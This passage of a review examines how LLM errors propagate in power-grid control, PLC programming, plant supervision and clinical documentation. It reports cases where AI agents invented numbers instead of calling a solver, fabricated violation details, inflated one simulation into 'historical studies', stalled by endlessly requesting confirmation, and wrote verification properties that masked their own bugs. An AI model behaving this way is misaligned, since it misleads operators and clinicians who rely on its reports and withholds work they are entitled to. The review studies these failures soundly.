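Gemini's share of answers within 5% of the correct value fell from 54% to 22% when the prompt gave the same data in JSON, a structured format for software, and asked for every iteration. The simpler prompt's advantage did not hold when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 100 new cases, where the best result, 53%, came from a prompt that asked for the iterations. The ranking of the models and the overall level of accuracy did hold.

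*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), a broader test released in November, tested ten LLMs, again without tools, on 200 deliberately hard questions written by hand. Two of the researchers graded every answer without knowing which model had written it, and they agreed on 98% of the grades before discussing the rest. The table gives the share of correct answers for all ten models together and for the best one.

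| Type of question | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a quantity or the best decision | 31% | 60% |
| Which parts of the network connect | 30% | 70% |
| Which voltages, lines or generators exceed a limit | 22% | 62.5% |
| Questions that may rest on a false premise | 55% | 87.5% |
| Questions that may lack necessary information | 59% | 87.5% |
| Overall | 39% | 73.5% |

The overall 39% makes LLMs look worse than they are, because six of the ten models are small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and none is among the strongest now available. But even the best model got more than a third of the limit-checking questions wrong, and checking limits is central to an operator's job. An answer could fail by missing a real violation or by reporting one that didn't exist. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report these errors separately, although a missed overload can damage a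 line while a false one mostly wastes money.

One question is which way active power flows along a lossless line with voltage magnitudes of 1.00 and 1.01 p.u. at its two ends. The direction depends on the voltage angles, which the question omits, so the correct response is that it can't be determined, even though power might seem to flow from the higher voltage to the lower. Across the ten models, 41% of responses to unanswerable questions like this were correct, compared with 78% for questions with enough information. The prompts didn't include an invitation to decline, and an operator's prompt probably wouldn't either.

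GPT-5.4 was also slow, taking a median of more than three minutes for the questions on limits. A conventional solver can handle a much larger network in seconds.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) calls hallucinated outputs and inconsistent numerical reasoning incompatible with safety-critical decision support. The two benchmarks support this for LLMs that do the calculations themselves. But developers of grid assistants usually leave the arithmetic to a solver, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 improved significantly when it received feedback from a solver or a verified map of the network.

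### GridMind and other assistants that call a solver

GridMind follows this design. Its developers at Argonne National Laboratory tested it in 2025 with six LLMs on standard network models. On a network with 118 buses, all six produced a correct dispatch every time.

The second task was to find the five lines whose failure would do the most damage. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and gave 165%. Either the other five models overlooked the worst outage on the network, or GPT-5 Mini misreported an overload or perhaps started from different operating conditions. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy because it has no reference answer for the task, although an ordinary power-flow run for each outage would have shown which figure was right.

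The problem is subtler in a printed session, where GridMind reported that the solver had converged with no violations, but also that the power stations were producing 3,868 MW for a load of 4,242 MW. This is impossible on a real grid, where supply must always match load plus losses. The assistant pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested causes, such as a mismatch in how the software scales the loads. Most likely, the total left out the generator that balances the system, since the paper describes a network with 54 generators and the session lists only 53.

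Argonne says that all of GridMind's numerical results come from trusted, tested tools and are verified before the user sees them. The session is consistent with the first part, since every number came from the software, but the total was still misleading. An operator who saw only the total might have started another power station that the grid didn't need.

No grid operators took part in the tests, and the developers didn't simulate the seconds after a fault. They mention that the system logs "occasional factual slips" by the LLMs but don't say how many.

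*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a separate project with almost the same name, describes an agent that studies whether the grid can accept a new power plant or large load. Shamseldein has a patent application pending on the design. When asked during development for the largest load that one bus could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling the solver. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. A planner who believed the answer could approve a data centre more than 30 times too large for its connection, though a study like this normally goes through months of review afterwards.

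That failure shows how an LLM can bypass its tools, but it is an anecdote. Shamseldein later asked two models, including DeepSeek-R1, eight capacity questions each. Neither made up a number, even with the extra safeguards switched off, but eight questions are too few to show that the problem has gone away.

In the main test, with DeepSeek-V3 on 50 requests, the agent chose the right tool, or rightly chose none, 84% of the time. Most of the failures were on the cautious side, such as asking for details that the user had already given. GPT-4o took this to an extreme in a small trial and asked for confirmation so often that it never ran a single study. Other errors during development were less benign:

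- The agent filled in a missing value with a default and went ahead.
- Asked a follow-up question, it made up details of a violation instead of looking up the stored result.
- It described a simulation from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made one run look like a body of evidence.

*Grid-Orch* (2026), on a similar assistant for local distribution networks, warns of related mistakes in which the LLM picks a plausible but wrong tool, misreads an intermediate result, or assumes a parameter that nobody specified. In all of these cases the solver can work correctly, but either it solves the wrong problem or the LLM misdescribes its result.

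Developers sometimes claim more than they have measured. In February 2026, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues presented an offline assistant in *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*. It runs a simulation script and has a small LLM explain the output. They write that this design "effectively prevented" invented numbers. Their examples on a 40-bus model of Hawaii are fine, including a correct reading of 27.60 MW at one bus, but they don't count errors over a larger set of questions. Their main score measures how closely an answer matches the meaning of a reference text, so an answer with one wrong digit would score nearly as well as a correct one. They also found that fine-tuning on textbook material gave the model a more professional engineering tone, which presumably makes any mistakes harder to spot.

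### eGridGPT: one test, and a plan for the rest

eGridGPT, the prototype from Kroposki's laboratory, is the project aimed most directly at advising operators during an emergency. The plan is careful. After the simulation on the digital twin, the software discards any suggestion that would cause a serious disruption, and the operator sees only what is left.

As of their May 2024 report, Choi and colleagues had tested eGridGPT only on the clerical task of matching equipment names. A utility's control-room model and long-term planning model often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks matching them. Using Mistral 7B, a small open model, eGridGPT produced a list of matches within a minute.

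To check the list, Choi and colleagues used it to copy the grid's current state into the planning model, then simulated one event in both models. The power flow on a major route and the frequency at one 500,000-volt bus were very similar in the two simulations. This agreement is encouraging, but they don't report how many names the LLM matched correctly. The results could have been just as close even if it had confused two breakers on a distant minor line.

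The digital twin is supposed to catch bad advice, but it can only do so if its model matches the real grid. If it took its switch positions from a faulty list of names, it could approve an action that overloads a line, and the operator would see a suggestion that had apparently passed a simulation.

The report also proposes to benchmark eGridGPT on the certification exam that American grid operators must pass, but it gives no score. Kroposki's later slides add the alarm assistant with its Y/N prompts and a tool for outage studies meant to run 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, but they contain no test results for either.

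### Incidents on working grids

These studies cannot establish whether a generative model has already caused an incident on a working grid. They used benchmark questions, simulated networks or offline copies of a utility's model, so no wrong answer could reach a customer. They do show that such an incident is possible and roughly what it might look like.

Operating records might not show whether an AI assistant contributed to an incident. If an operator follows a bad suggestion and opens the wrong breaker, the control system logs an operator's command. Unless the utility had kept the assistant's output, an investigator would attribute the event to human error. A lack of reported incidents involving these assistants is therefore weak evidence that there haven't been any. Choi and colleagues plan to address this by having eGridGPT record the time of each outcome and whether it came from the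 software or the operator.

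## Industrial automation

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs a short program in repeated passes called scans, often many times a second. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs, which control equipment such as motors and valves. An LLM can write this program before the plant starts, choose setpoints and operating modes while the plant runs, or explain alarms and procedures to the staff. A bad answer about an alarm affects one decision, but a mistake in the program recurs on every scan until someone corrects it.

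### Invented names in controller code

PLC programs refer to each signal by a name, or tag, and use ready-made function blocks for common jobs such as timing. An LLM may write PT_104_HI at a site where the signal is named PAH_104, or give a timer block an input it doesn't have. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 146 programs that failed to compile by the first error the compiler reported. That error was an invalid variable reference in 21 programs and misuse of a function block in 4.

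Fixing the compiler error can be more dangerous than the error itself. An engineer in a hurry, or an agent working from the compiler's message, may declare the missing name as a new variable. The program then compiles, but nothing writes to the variable, so it keeps its starting value of false. If the variable was supposed to signal high pressure, the program runs as though the pressure were always normal.

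A similar fault can affect outputs. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested code from one model after their software had reviewed, compiled and run it. The required output was missing in 18.2% of the checks.

### An interlock with one contact inverted

An alarm tells somebody that a condition needs attention, while an interlock blocks or triggers an action by itself. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws this distinction for the Large Hadron Collider, and it applies equally to a factory. Consider a heated vessel whose heater must switch off when the pressure is too high, unless a technician has turned a bypass key to test the pressure switch. The rule is

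heater = start AND NOT (high pressure AND NOT bypass).

In ladder logic, which draws a program like an electrical circuit, "NOT bypass" is a normally closed contact. Suppose the LLM draws a normally open one instead. The rule becomes

heater = start AND NOT (high pressure AND bypass).

The table shows what each program does while the start command is on.

| Pressure | Bypass key | Correct program | Inverted contact |
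|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Heater on | Heater on |
| Normal | On | Heater on | Heater on |
| High | Off | Heater off | **Heater on** |
| High | On | Heater on | **Heater off** |

Both programs compile, and both give the same results in a test of normal operation, which covers only the first two rows. Testing the third row reveals the fault. With the heater running and the key off, the tester sets the pressure input to high and checks that the heater output switches off.

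An engineer can test all four combinations of two on/off inputs in a few minutes, but twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, and timers and latches add to the work. A model checker searches for any reachable state that breaks a stated rule, such as "if the pressure is high and the bypass is off, the heater is off". CERN's model checker for PLC code, PLCverif, has been in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026).

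None of this shows whether the pressure switch works. Testing it requires raising the pressure at the switch and also disconnecting its wire, since a lost signal should count as high pressure. *Design and Verification of the JUNO Liquid Filling Control System* (2025), on the controls of a neutrino detector, describes two principles that limit the damage from such faults. The safety logic works independently of the normal control logic, and any failure starts the safe action by default. A separate pressure trip would therefore protect the vessel even if the contact were inverted, unless the same LLM had written the trip with the same error.

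Tu and colleagues describe a similar published case. In a simulated refinery section, the program had to select 500 when flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. One generated program compiled, but a later line overwrote the 2500 whenever flow was also low. Tu and colleagues inferred this from the code without running it. Testing each condition separately would presumably not have revealed the error.

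### How much generated code works

LLM4PLC, an early attempt to deal with these problems published in 2024, fed compiler and model-checker messages back to the LLM, with an engineer guiding the process. Agents4PLC divided the work among several agents, used PLCverif for checking, and supplied 117 test tasks that later researchers have reused. AutoPLC looked up earlier examples and repaired the code using the equipment vendor's compiler.

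Two groups re-ran all three in 2026. Chen and colleagues used 301 tasks and eight LLMs, and counted a program as correct only if every output matched the reference program's after every scan. Tu and colleagues used seven LLMs and 65 tasks in which the new code had to fit into an existing plant project. Their behaviour score is the average share of outputs that matched the reference exactly, so it isn't a pass rate.

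| Method | Compiles (Chen) | Correct (Chen) | Compiles (Tu) | Behaviour score out of 100 (Tu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 84.9% | 74.6% | – | – |
| LLM4PLC | 90.5% | 74.4% | 58.7% | 22.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 88.2% | 76.3% | 71.2% | 30.3 |
| AutoPLC | 72.3% | 62.9% | 81.5% | 31.4 |
| The group's own new method | 94.9% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 52.2 |

In Chen and colleagues' test, code from LLM4PLC compiled more often than code from the LLM alone, but it was not correct more often. The comparison is a little unfair to LLM4PLC because they left out the formal checking in its original design.

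Each group's method also performs best on that group's own tasks, and the advantage may not carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o on their tasks, 45.9% of the programs were correct, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o alone. This is a large drop, but it may understate what SemaPLC can do, because they had to adapt it and cap its budget.

A program reported as "verified" can also fail some of its required properties. On the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, Tu and colleagues report that 99.2% of SemaPLC's programs compiled and 72.6% achieved a "verified pass". A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties for its task, and tasks average about five properties. A program could therefore fail the only property about high pressure and still pass. The measure can also understate correctness, because it counts a property as failed whenever the model checker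 reaches no verdict. In a separate set of SemaPLC programs, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers.

The errors that survive checking seem to be concentrated in cases where an input exceeds its limits, as the interlock example would suggest. With every check switched on, 7.1% of Tu and colleagues' output checks gave a wrong value in normal operation, compared with 17.3% when an input exceeded its limits. Part of that gap may only reflect how many scenarios of each kind they ran.

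A test that checks only the final outputs can also miss errors. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly. In 98 of them, the outputs were correct again by the last scan, so such a test would have passed them. One was a shift register, which should move a row of bits along by one place. Instead, it copied a single new value into all four places, and a reset two scans later hid the mistake. If those bits had been driving valves, all four valves could have moved.

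*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated machines. In one typical failure, the program issues its commands in the right order, closing a gripper, waiting a fixed time and then raising the lift. But if the gripper closes more slowly than usual, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately, because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran and 32% of the hard material-handling cases. About 98% of all its cases had passed a check of the program's format and signals. The simulated machines have not been compared with real ones, so these percentages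 are better for ranking tasks than for predicting accidents.

Adding checks to the generation process made little difference in the matched comparison. GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 61.1% of cases, and the four methods built on it, including SemaPLC, ranged from 52.9% to 63.0%.

Generated code is nevertheless already in use outside the laboratory. Tu and colleagues, most of whom work at Midea and the robot maker KUKA, have integrated SemaPLC into KUKA's engineering software and report that PLC development time fell by an average of 45% in internal projects. This figure is the companies' own estimate and does not measure errors.

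### Choosing setpoints while the plant runs

Suppose a reactor needs 40 cubic metres of cooling water an hour. The LLM sends 40, but the flow controller works in US gallons per minute, so the right number is 176. Because 40 is within the controller's range, the controller accepts it and holds the flow steady at about 9 cubic metres an hour. With less than a quarter of the water it needs, the reactor heats up until an operator intervenes or the trip system shuts it down.

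The most detailed experiment with live supervision had good results. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) had LLMs supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant that is unstable without control. The model received a summary of the plant's state at regular intervals and whenever an alarm went off. It could change setpoints within limits, switch on ready-made protective functions, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing, but it could not operate valves directly. Each model supervised 39 two-day runs, covering 13 scenarios with three sets of measurement noise each.

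| Supervisor | Runs that stayed within all hard limits | Right diagnosis at least once in the run |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic control only) | 24 of 39 | – |
| Conventional advanced control | 39 of 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% |

The LLMs did not beat the conventional advanced control, which engineers had tuned for this plant. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within its limits in the five most dangerous scenarios, but it identified the cause in only 2 of 15 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort identified it in all 15. So the protective functions engineers had built beforehand probably account for much of the safety record, and the LLM mainly contributed the diagnosis.

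In one of the three failures, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a change in feed composition as a sticking valve, and its corrections let a vessel overfill. In another, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have settled by itself and drained the same vessel until the plant tripped. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly, then dropped that diagnosis and acted on a fault that didn't exist. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention, though only one of those 42 ended badly.

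The result also depended on how Alhazmi presented the data. At first, the summary listed the target for product grade next to the measured value without stating the difference. When he lowered the target, Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of the three runs, and the grade stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary stated the difference, the model corrected the grade every time.

The models' performance outside these scenarios is much less certain. Alhazmi didn't simulate faulty sensors, and every dangerous scenario had a ready-made remedy that the model only needed to switch on. Even for similar scenarios, no trips in 39 runs is compatible with a true trip rate of up to about 7%.

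*OperAItor* (2026) tested four smaller models on a harder task, responding to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an LLM, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With an LLM and a check on its actions, three of the four models reduced this to between 5 and 8. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action could have kept the plant running, so 5 stops is close to the best possible result for one-step decisions. Adding a second LLM to review the proposed actions made the outcome worse in some configurations.

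*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compares an LLM with model predictive control, a standard method that calculates the best moves from a mathematical model. The LLM set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. It did better than the standard method when the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, with at most about 36% of the accumulated error. It did worse when the column only had to hold steady against disturbances, with about ten times the standard method's error. A second LLM also failed at holding the column steady. In some runs the LLM abandoned the product specification, which a one-line change to the prompt prevented in a small test.

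Rosenthal also counted how often a simulated look-ahead blocked the LLM's proposals after a rise in feed flow. It blocked none of 120 proposals at the normal operating point, but 23 of 120 and 25 of 120 at two others. Not every blocked proposal was a dangerous mistake. In a larger set of runs, 534 of 590 interventions occurred where the product specification was exactly at a safety limit, so even a sensible target could trigger the check.

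For buildings, Rosenthal cites a single ventilation case by Nogueira and Skogestad, in which each control loop has its own LLM agent and a fixed priority rule settles conflicts. Alhazmi describes attempts to place a language model inside a fast control loop as small feasibility demonstrations. For robot-like machines, the nearest measured case is Kim and colleagues' grippers and lifts, although the LLM wrote the program beforehand and did not steer the machine.

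### Why checking a program is stronger than checking advice

A PLC program stays the same after engineers approve it, so they can spend days checking it, try rare combinations of inputs, and know that the program on the line is the one they tested. If a model checker proves the heater rule, the proof covers every combination of pressure and key position, including those that won't occur for ten years.

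Live advice is new every time, so a check covers only one proposal and has to finish while the plant is moving. It also has to predict what the plant will do next. Alhazmi's look-ahead simulation could pass an action that later contributed to a trip, because it didn't know the true disturbance. Two of his three failures developed through a series of actions that were each acceptable by themselves. (Removing the checks altogether made no difference to Claude Sonnet 5's 39 runs, which is a credit to the model but means that those runs barely tested the checks.)

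Checking a program beforehand is only as good as the specification, and LLMs increasingly write the specification too. Kim and colleagues describe a program, written with Agents4PLC, that had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The input X22 confirms that the receiver has the workpiece. The program instead treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper, but X22 could never come on while the gripper was closed. The LLM had also written the properties for the model checker and made the same error there, so the program passed the check. It then got stuck in all three test conditions.

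This mistake is fairly safe when it only keeps a machine from running, but it would be unsafe in the heater program. If the LLM interprets the key's signal as "protection on" instead of "bypass on", it will write an inverted contact and the property "if the pressure is high and the key signal is on, the heater is off". The inverted program satisfies this property for every possible input, so the engineers receive a valid proof that the program follows the wrong rule.

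Separating test writing from code writing helps only partly. Chen and colleagues had the same LLM write tests and code in separate conversations, then used the tests to choose among five programs. With compiler repairs included, this raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. But they acknowledge that the same misreading of the requirements can still appear in both the tests and the code. It is safer for an engineer to write the properties from the plant's hazard study, or at least to run the program against a model of the machine that someone else built. Kim and colleagues found the X22 error by running the program in a simulator.

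Specifications need human review. Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, and the engineers found defects in the answer keys of 43. Some of the properties were tautologies, which every program satisfies.

Formal checking often doesn't finish. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Agents4PLC verified only 11 of 100 programs and ran out of time on 69. The 11 verified programs completed their tasks without a safety violation in 37 of 40 cases, but they may have been the easy ones.

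### Alarms, procedures and maintenance

An AI assistant that explains a procedure can invent a step. For example, it might tell a technician to open drain valve V-12 before removing a pump that has no V-12. A careful technician would stop and ask, losing half an hour, but another might open nearby valve V-21 instead, which may drain a line that is still in use. An invented step that can be carried out is worse, because the technician will find nothing on site to show that it is wrong. "Reset the trip and restart before inspecting the seal" sounds like a normal instruction, but following it would put a leaking pump back under pressure.

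Gavin Halse, a consultant and former process engineer, warns in I&C's *The AI skills every engineer now needs* (2026) that LLMs can make up references to standards, parameter values and product features. He recommends that only people do safety calculations and give final design approval. His warning is professional advice and does not measure how often these errors occur.

Alhazmi's diagnosis scores give some idea of how often an alarm assistant might be wrong. The models named the right cause in 74% to 85% of runs. These scores are generous, because a run counted as correct if any of up to 12 answers was right, and an operator may act on the first. As the low-effort failure shows, an operator who wrongly believes that a valve is sticking may work on the valve while the real problem continues.

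False alarms also cause harm. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists unnecessary downtime and mistakes by distracted operators among their effects. It recommends training staff to check AI output against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A technician working on a pump, for example, would read the pressure gauge before opening anything.

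### Incidents in working plants

The overfilled vessels, dropped workpieces and plant trips in these studies all happened in simulation. CISA also describes equipment damage and production halts as possible consequences of false information from AI.

A confirmed plant incident would need a physical effect, such as a spill or an unplanned shutdown, and a record that traces the effect to the model's output. A coding agent deleting a company's database or taking down its website is a serious failure of ordinary software, but it belongs in a separate count unless it also disturbs the plant's industrial process.

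As in a grid control room, the record will often be the harder part to obtain. A generated program looks like any other once it is in a PLC, so the plant would have to store the prompt, the model version and the original draft alongside the program.

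## Clinical systems

A hospital treats an infection through a feedback loop much like the one that keeps a grid's voltage steady. Nurses measure temperature and blood pressure, the laboratory counts white cells, and the results go into the patient's record. A doctor compares them with the values expected in a recovering patient and orders an antibiotic. A nurse or a pump delivers it, and the measuring starts again. In control terms, the patient is the process, the record and scans are the state estimate, and the orders and devices are the actuators.

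The comparison fails in some important ways. No instrument measures most of a patient's history, so nobody can check "no chest pain" against a meter. Patients can disagree with the target, for instance by preferring a clear head to less pain. A clinic may not see the patient again for six months, so a mistake in the record can affect treatment for a long time. A nurse can't take back a drug the way a tap changer can step back after going one step too far, though some drugs have antidotes. Nobody has an equation for a patient that would support the kind of stability condition Du and Chan propose.

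Instability therefore needs a looser meaning here. A wrong output destabilises care if it makes the patient worse and staff respond in the wrong way, such as by raising the dose of the drug that caused the trouble. It also destabilises care if staff continue a wrong treatment because of an entry in the record, or if false entries and alarms take up so much of a ward's time that other patients' care suffers.

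Suppose a draft note lists a diabetes drug the patient has never taken, and each later doctor copies the list forward. After a year, four notes list the drug, and they look like separate observations even though they all repeat one error. A similar fault occurs in a control system when an estimator stops taking measurements and runs on its own past output.

### From speech to transcript

An ambient scribe's transcript can contain invented words even before an LLM drafts the note, because many modern speech recognisers generate likely text from sound.

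The best-known evidence dates from spring 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe 13,140 short clips from interviews with a control group and people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the clips. In one, a speaker described a rescuer arriving and Whisper added a worker in critical shock. The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, a category that covered violence and made-up health conditions but also fake website links.

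The researchers looked for possible hallucinations by running each clip through the model twice and comparing the outputs, so they missed any invented content that was the same both times. By December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 clips that had failed still did.

Silence seems to be part of the cause. Transcripts of clips with longer pauses were more likely to contain invented text, and the rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, who pause more, against 1.2% for the controls. Consultations have plenty of silence, for example while the doctor listens to the patient's chest, and a sentence invented then could easily be mistaken for a finding.

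*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 still wrote text for 87% of clips that contained no speech. Adjusting the model's internal activations cut this to 27% but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four speech models other than Whisper wrote text for between 25% and 36% of noise recordings. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because five other companies' services invented nothing on the same 187 clips Whisper was tested on. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored any other system.

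None of these percentages is an error rate for consultations, because the 2026 tests deliberately used noise and the 2023 clips were interviews about Cinderella and life after a stroke. A scribe may also use a different speech recogniser or remove silence before transcription.

### Draft notes and how serious their errors are

The most useful figures come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that rated the severity of errors as well as counting them. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), they checked 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as serious.

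| Error in the draft | Notes with the error | Notes with a serious one |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information misused | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 32% | 5.3% |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). The serious hallucinations included a statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

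"Real information misused" covers things somebody said that ended up in the wrong place, such as a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's list. The transcript doesn't support such an entry, so it is also a hallucination by the definition used for other systems. Counting these entries along with inventions would put the hallucination rate between 11.5% and 21%, depending on how many notes contained both errors.

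If the 5.3% held for all 7,545 drafts, then over two months these 31 doctors received about 400 drafts with a serious error. The estimate is rough because the doctors were volunteers who rated their own visits from memory, and most checked fewer drafts than the 20 requested.

The commentary *Beyond human ears* mentions studies with lower hallucination rates, around 1–3%, and points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, by Allaf and Ozcan (2026), makes a related argument about LLMs that advise orthodontists: a total counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acts on the protocol may hurt somebody.

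Some of the worst entries turn a gap into a fact. Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, had 16 specialists test two scribes with actors as patients. One doctor found "none" under allergies although nobody had asked. Others reported invented examination findings, and a neurologist complained that the scribes wrote "MS" where a doctor would have listed several possible diagnoses. "None" is more dangerous than a blank, because a blank prompts the next nurse to ask. (The scenarios were deliberately difficult, with interruptions and translators.)

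Other errors are too odd to do damage. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". The clinic also caught a draft that advised a heart patient, who had talked about past cancer treatment, to continue chemotherapy. This second error is more worrying because it reads like normal advice.

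Omissions are even harder to notice. A researcher quoted in The Hospitalist warns that a note with something missing still reads coherently. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six primary-care products tested. A scribe also can't record information that nobody says aloud.

### Do clinicians write better notes?

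Doctors' notes can also include things that nobody said. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real visits to compare notes by Suki, a commercial AI scribe, with notes by specialists. Reviewers who didn't know how each note had been written found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. In separate ratings, they scored the AI notes higher for thoroughness and organisation.

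The specialists' 20% is a more useful baseline for a scribe than perfection, but it isn't quite a normal human error rate because they had never met the patients and worked only from the audio. The reviewers didn't rate severity, so the extra 11 percentage points could reflect trivial or dangerous errors. Suki employed some of the researchers, and the recordings excluded visits with audio too poor to transcribe.

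AI notes did much worse in a Veterans Health Administration study. According to UW Medicine (2026), the researchers gave recordings of five staged primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' on a 50-point quality scale. They were weakest on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, two of which were qualities where Suki's notes had beaten the specialists'.

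The recordings probably explain part of the contradiction. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. The product also matters, since one scribe can be much better than the average of 11. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, had results closer to those of Palm and colleagues. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, but the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate.

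In emergency care, the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of AI with human scribes in 710 visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Doctors also typed more and spent longer in the notes with AI. This extra effort mildly disrupts their work, even when every error gets corrected.

### How an invented drug could reach a patient

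One of the drafts at Davis told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had never proposed. The doctor reported the error. Suppose instead that it had gone unnoticed, and that the patient was already taking warfarin, which thins the blood. Aspirin on top of warfarin can cause serious bleeding. On a typical path from the note to the patient, the error would meet these checks:

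| Stage | Check | How the error could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note | The doctor reads and signs it | Aspirin for pain looks ordinary |
| Order | Somebody has to enter a prescription | A colleague enters it from the signed note |
| Order software | It compares the new drug with the medication list | Warfarin is missing from the list, or the doctor dismisses the warning |
| Pharmacy | A pharmacist reviews the prescription | The pharmacist relies on the same list |
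| Handover | A nurse explains the drug, and the patient may object | The patient assumes the doctor has a reason |

The doctor's review of the draft matters most because it is the only check by someone who heard the conversation. Later readers can only judge whether the entry makes sense. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. They may still have read those notes, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them. These figures don't measure how well doctors catch errors when they do read.

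The order software and the pharmacist can miss the same dangerous drug combination because both rely on the patient's medication list. In a made-up example, each misses one in ten dangerous combinations with warfarin. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same combination one time in 100. But if warfarin is missing from the list for one in 20 patients who take it, perhaps because a scribe left it out at an earlier visit, both miss at least one in 20. An omission and a hallucination can therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

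Aspirin can also bypass checks by the software, the pharmacist and the nurse because it needs no prescription. A patient who reads "start aspirin" in the visit summary can buy it on the way home. If the patient bleeds a week later, an emergency doctor who finds the aspirin in the record may stop it. If the bleeding is slow and causes only tiredness, the next clinic may renew the whole medication list, including the aspirin, and treat the tiredness as a new problem.

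### False details in summaries and advice

Hospitals use LLMs to summarise the many records that are too long to read in full. A summariser given a record with the aspirin line has no way to detect that another model invented it. If the summary repeats the line, the result is a propagated error, as when the dispatcher acted on a bad forecast.

Researchers test for hallucination by planting a false detail in the prompt and checking how it affects the output. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, gave six LLMs 300 short cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, sign or disease. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of answers treated the false detail as real or elaborated on it. A cautionary instruction in the prompt cut the average from 66% to 44%, while setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. The models tested are now old.

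A larger test, of 20 models, followed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. One recommendation told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk (HLTH: *Mount Sinai Study*, 2026). Errors in discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

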